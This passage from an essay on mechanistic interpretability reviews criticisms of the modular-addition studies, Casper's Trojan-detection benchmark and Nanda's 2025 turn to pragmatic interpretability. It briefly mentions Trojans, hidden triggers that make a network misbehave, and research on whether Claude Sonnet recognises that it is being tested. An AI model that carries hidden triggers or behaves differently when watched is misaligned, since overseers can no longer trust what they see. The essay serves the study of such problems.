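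The critics' first complaint is that the techniques work only on periodic tasks with few enough inputs to list. Even within arithmetic, the findings do not generalize far. Nikankin and colleagues found that, for each of the four operations, roughly 45% of the important neurons served only that operation. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix did worse than a general statistical summary of the same size on division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation.

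Real language models are also much harder to describe with formulas. In the mainline network, formulas could replace most of the neurons with almost no change in the loss. Adding two small numbers is among the simplest things that GPT-J does, but Kantamneni and Tegmark needed 4,587 of its neurons to get 80% of their test sums right, and their formulas for those neurons preserved about three quarters of that performance.

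Nanda accepts the criticism that researchers choose such tasks because they are easy. He says he picked, half by accident, a problem that was unusually easy to work on and that people cared about for other reasons. Success on an easy problem is weak evidence of how often the method will work on problems not selected for being easy. Nanda also thinks that people overrate the result and are too interested in the algorithm itself and in grokking.

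In a 2023 series of blog posts, Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, made the broader criticism that most interpretability research is not very productive and that engineers working on real safety problems seldom use its tools. As he discussed with AXRP (2023), he also helped develop a benchmark that tests whether such tools can find Trojans, hidden triggers that make a network misbehave. Like modular addition, the benchmark has the advantage of a known answer, but it also tests a task that engineers would want done. The 2022 work does not meet that standard of usefulness to engineers, since no one needed to find a fault in the mainline network.

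Research on language models suggests that a small study can tell people what to look for in a large model, but that its predictions still need to be tested there. Kantamneni and Tegmark took the Clock from the toy network as their hypothesis, and Goodfire says that its researchers wouldn't have found Llama's addition mechanism without earlier work on waves. But based on the small networks, Llama would be expected to add months modulo 12, and experiments on Llama showed that it doesn't.

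### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

By 2025 Nanda was leading the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and he no longer saw a way to understand deeply and reliably what an AI system is thinking. Wiblin interviewed him that year for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and in his summary of Nanda's view, the most ambitious vision of the field "is probably dead". Nanda had become "a big convert to probes", simple classifiers that read one piece of information from a model's activity, and he wanted a range of methods that each add some confidence.

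In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published at the start of December 2025, Nanda (2025) announced that his team had spent the past year moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team would now choose problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, and measure progress on proxy tasks, concrete tests that stand in for those problems. It called on researchers who share its goals to do the same. It also recommended trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and designing new ones only after those have failed.

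In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on Anthropic's work on whether its Claude Sonnet model recognises that it is being tested. In that work, steering the model by adding a direction to its activations worked better than more complex methods. This was a considerable change of mind for Nanda, who had made his name by reverse-engineering a network from its weights.

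*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* still accepts exploratory projects driven by curiosity if researchers start in a setting that is likely to be useful, limit their time and check the result on a proxy task. The 2022 project was quick enough to meet the time limit, but it would have had trouble meeting the other two conditions because Nanda chose its task out of curiosity, not for practical use.

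One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made a related objection, arguing that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will change the world, and that Newton or Darwin could not have done so. That is true of the successes, but it doesn't help a team choose among curiosity-driven projects, most of which lead nowhere. The post also makes a more modest claim than the objection implies, arguing only that more researchers should take the pragmatic approach than currently do.

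Others have continued to reverse-engineer models. The study of months in Llama appeared in May 2026, about five months after the announcement. Goodfire is now working on ways to find mechanisms like the addition module at scale.
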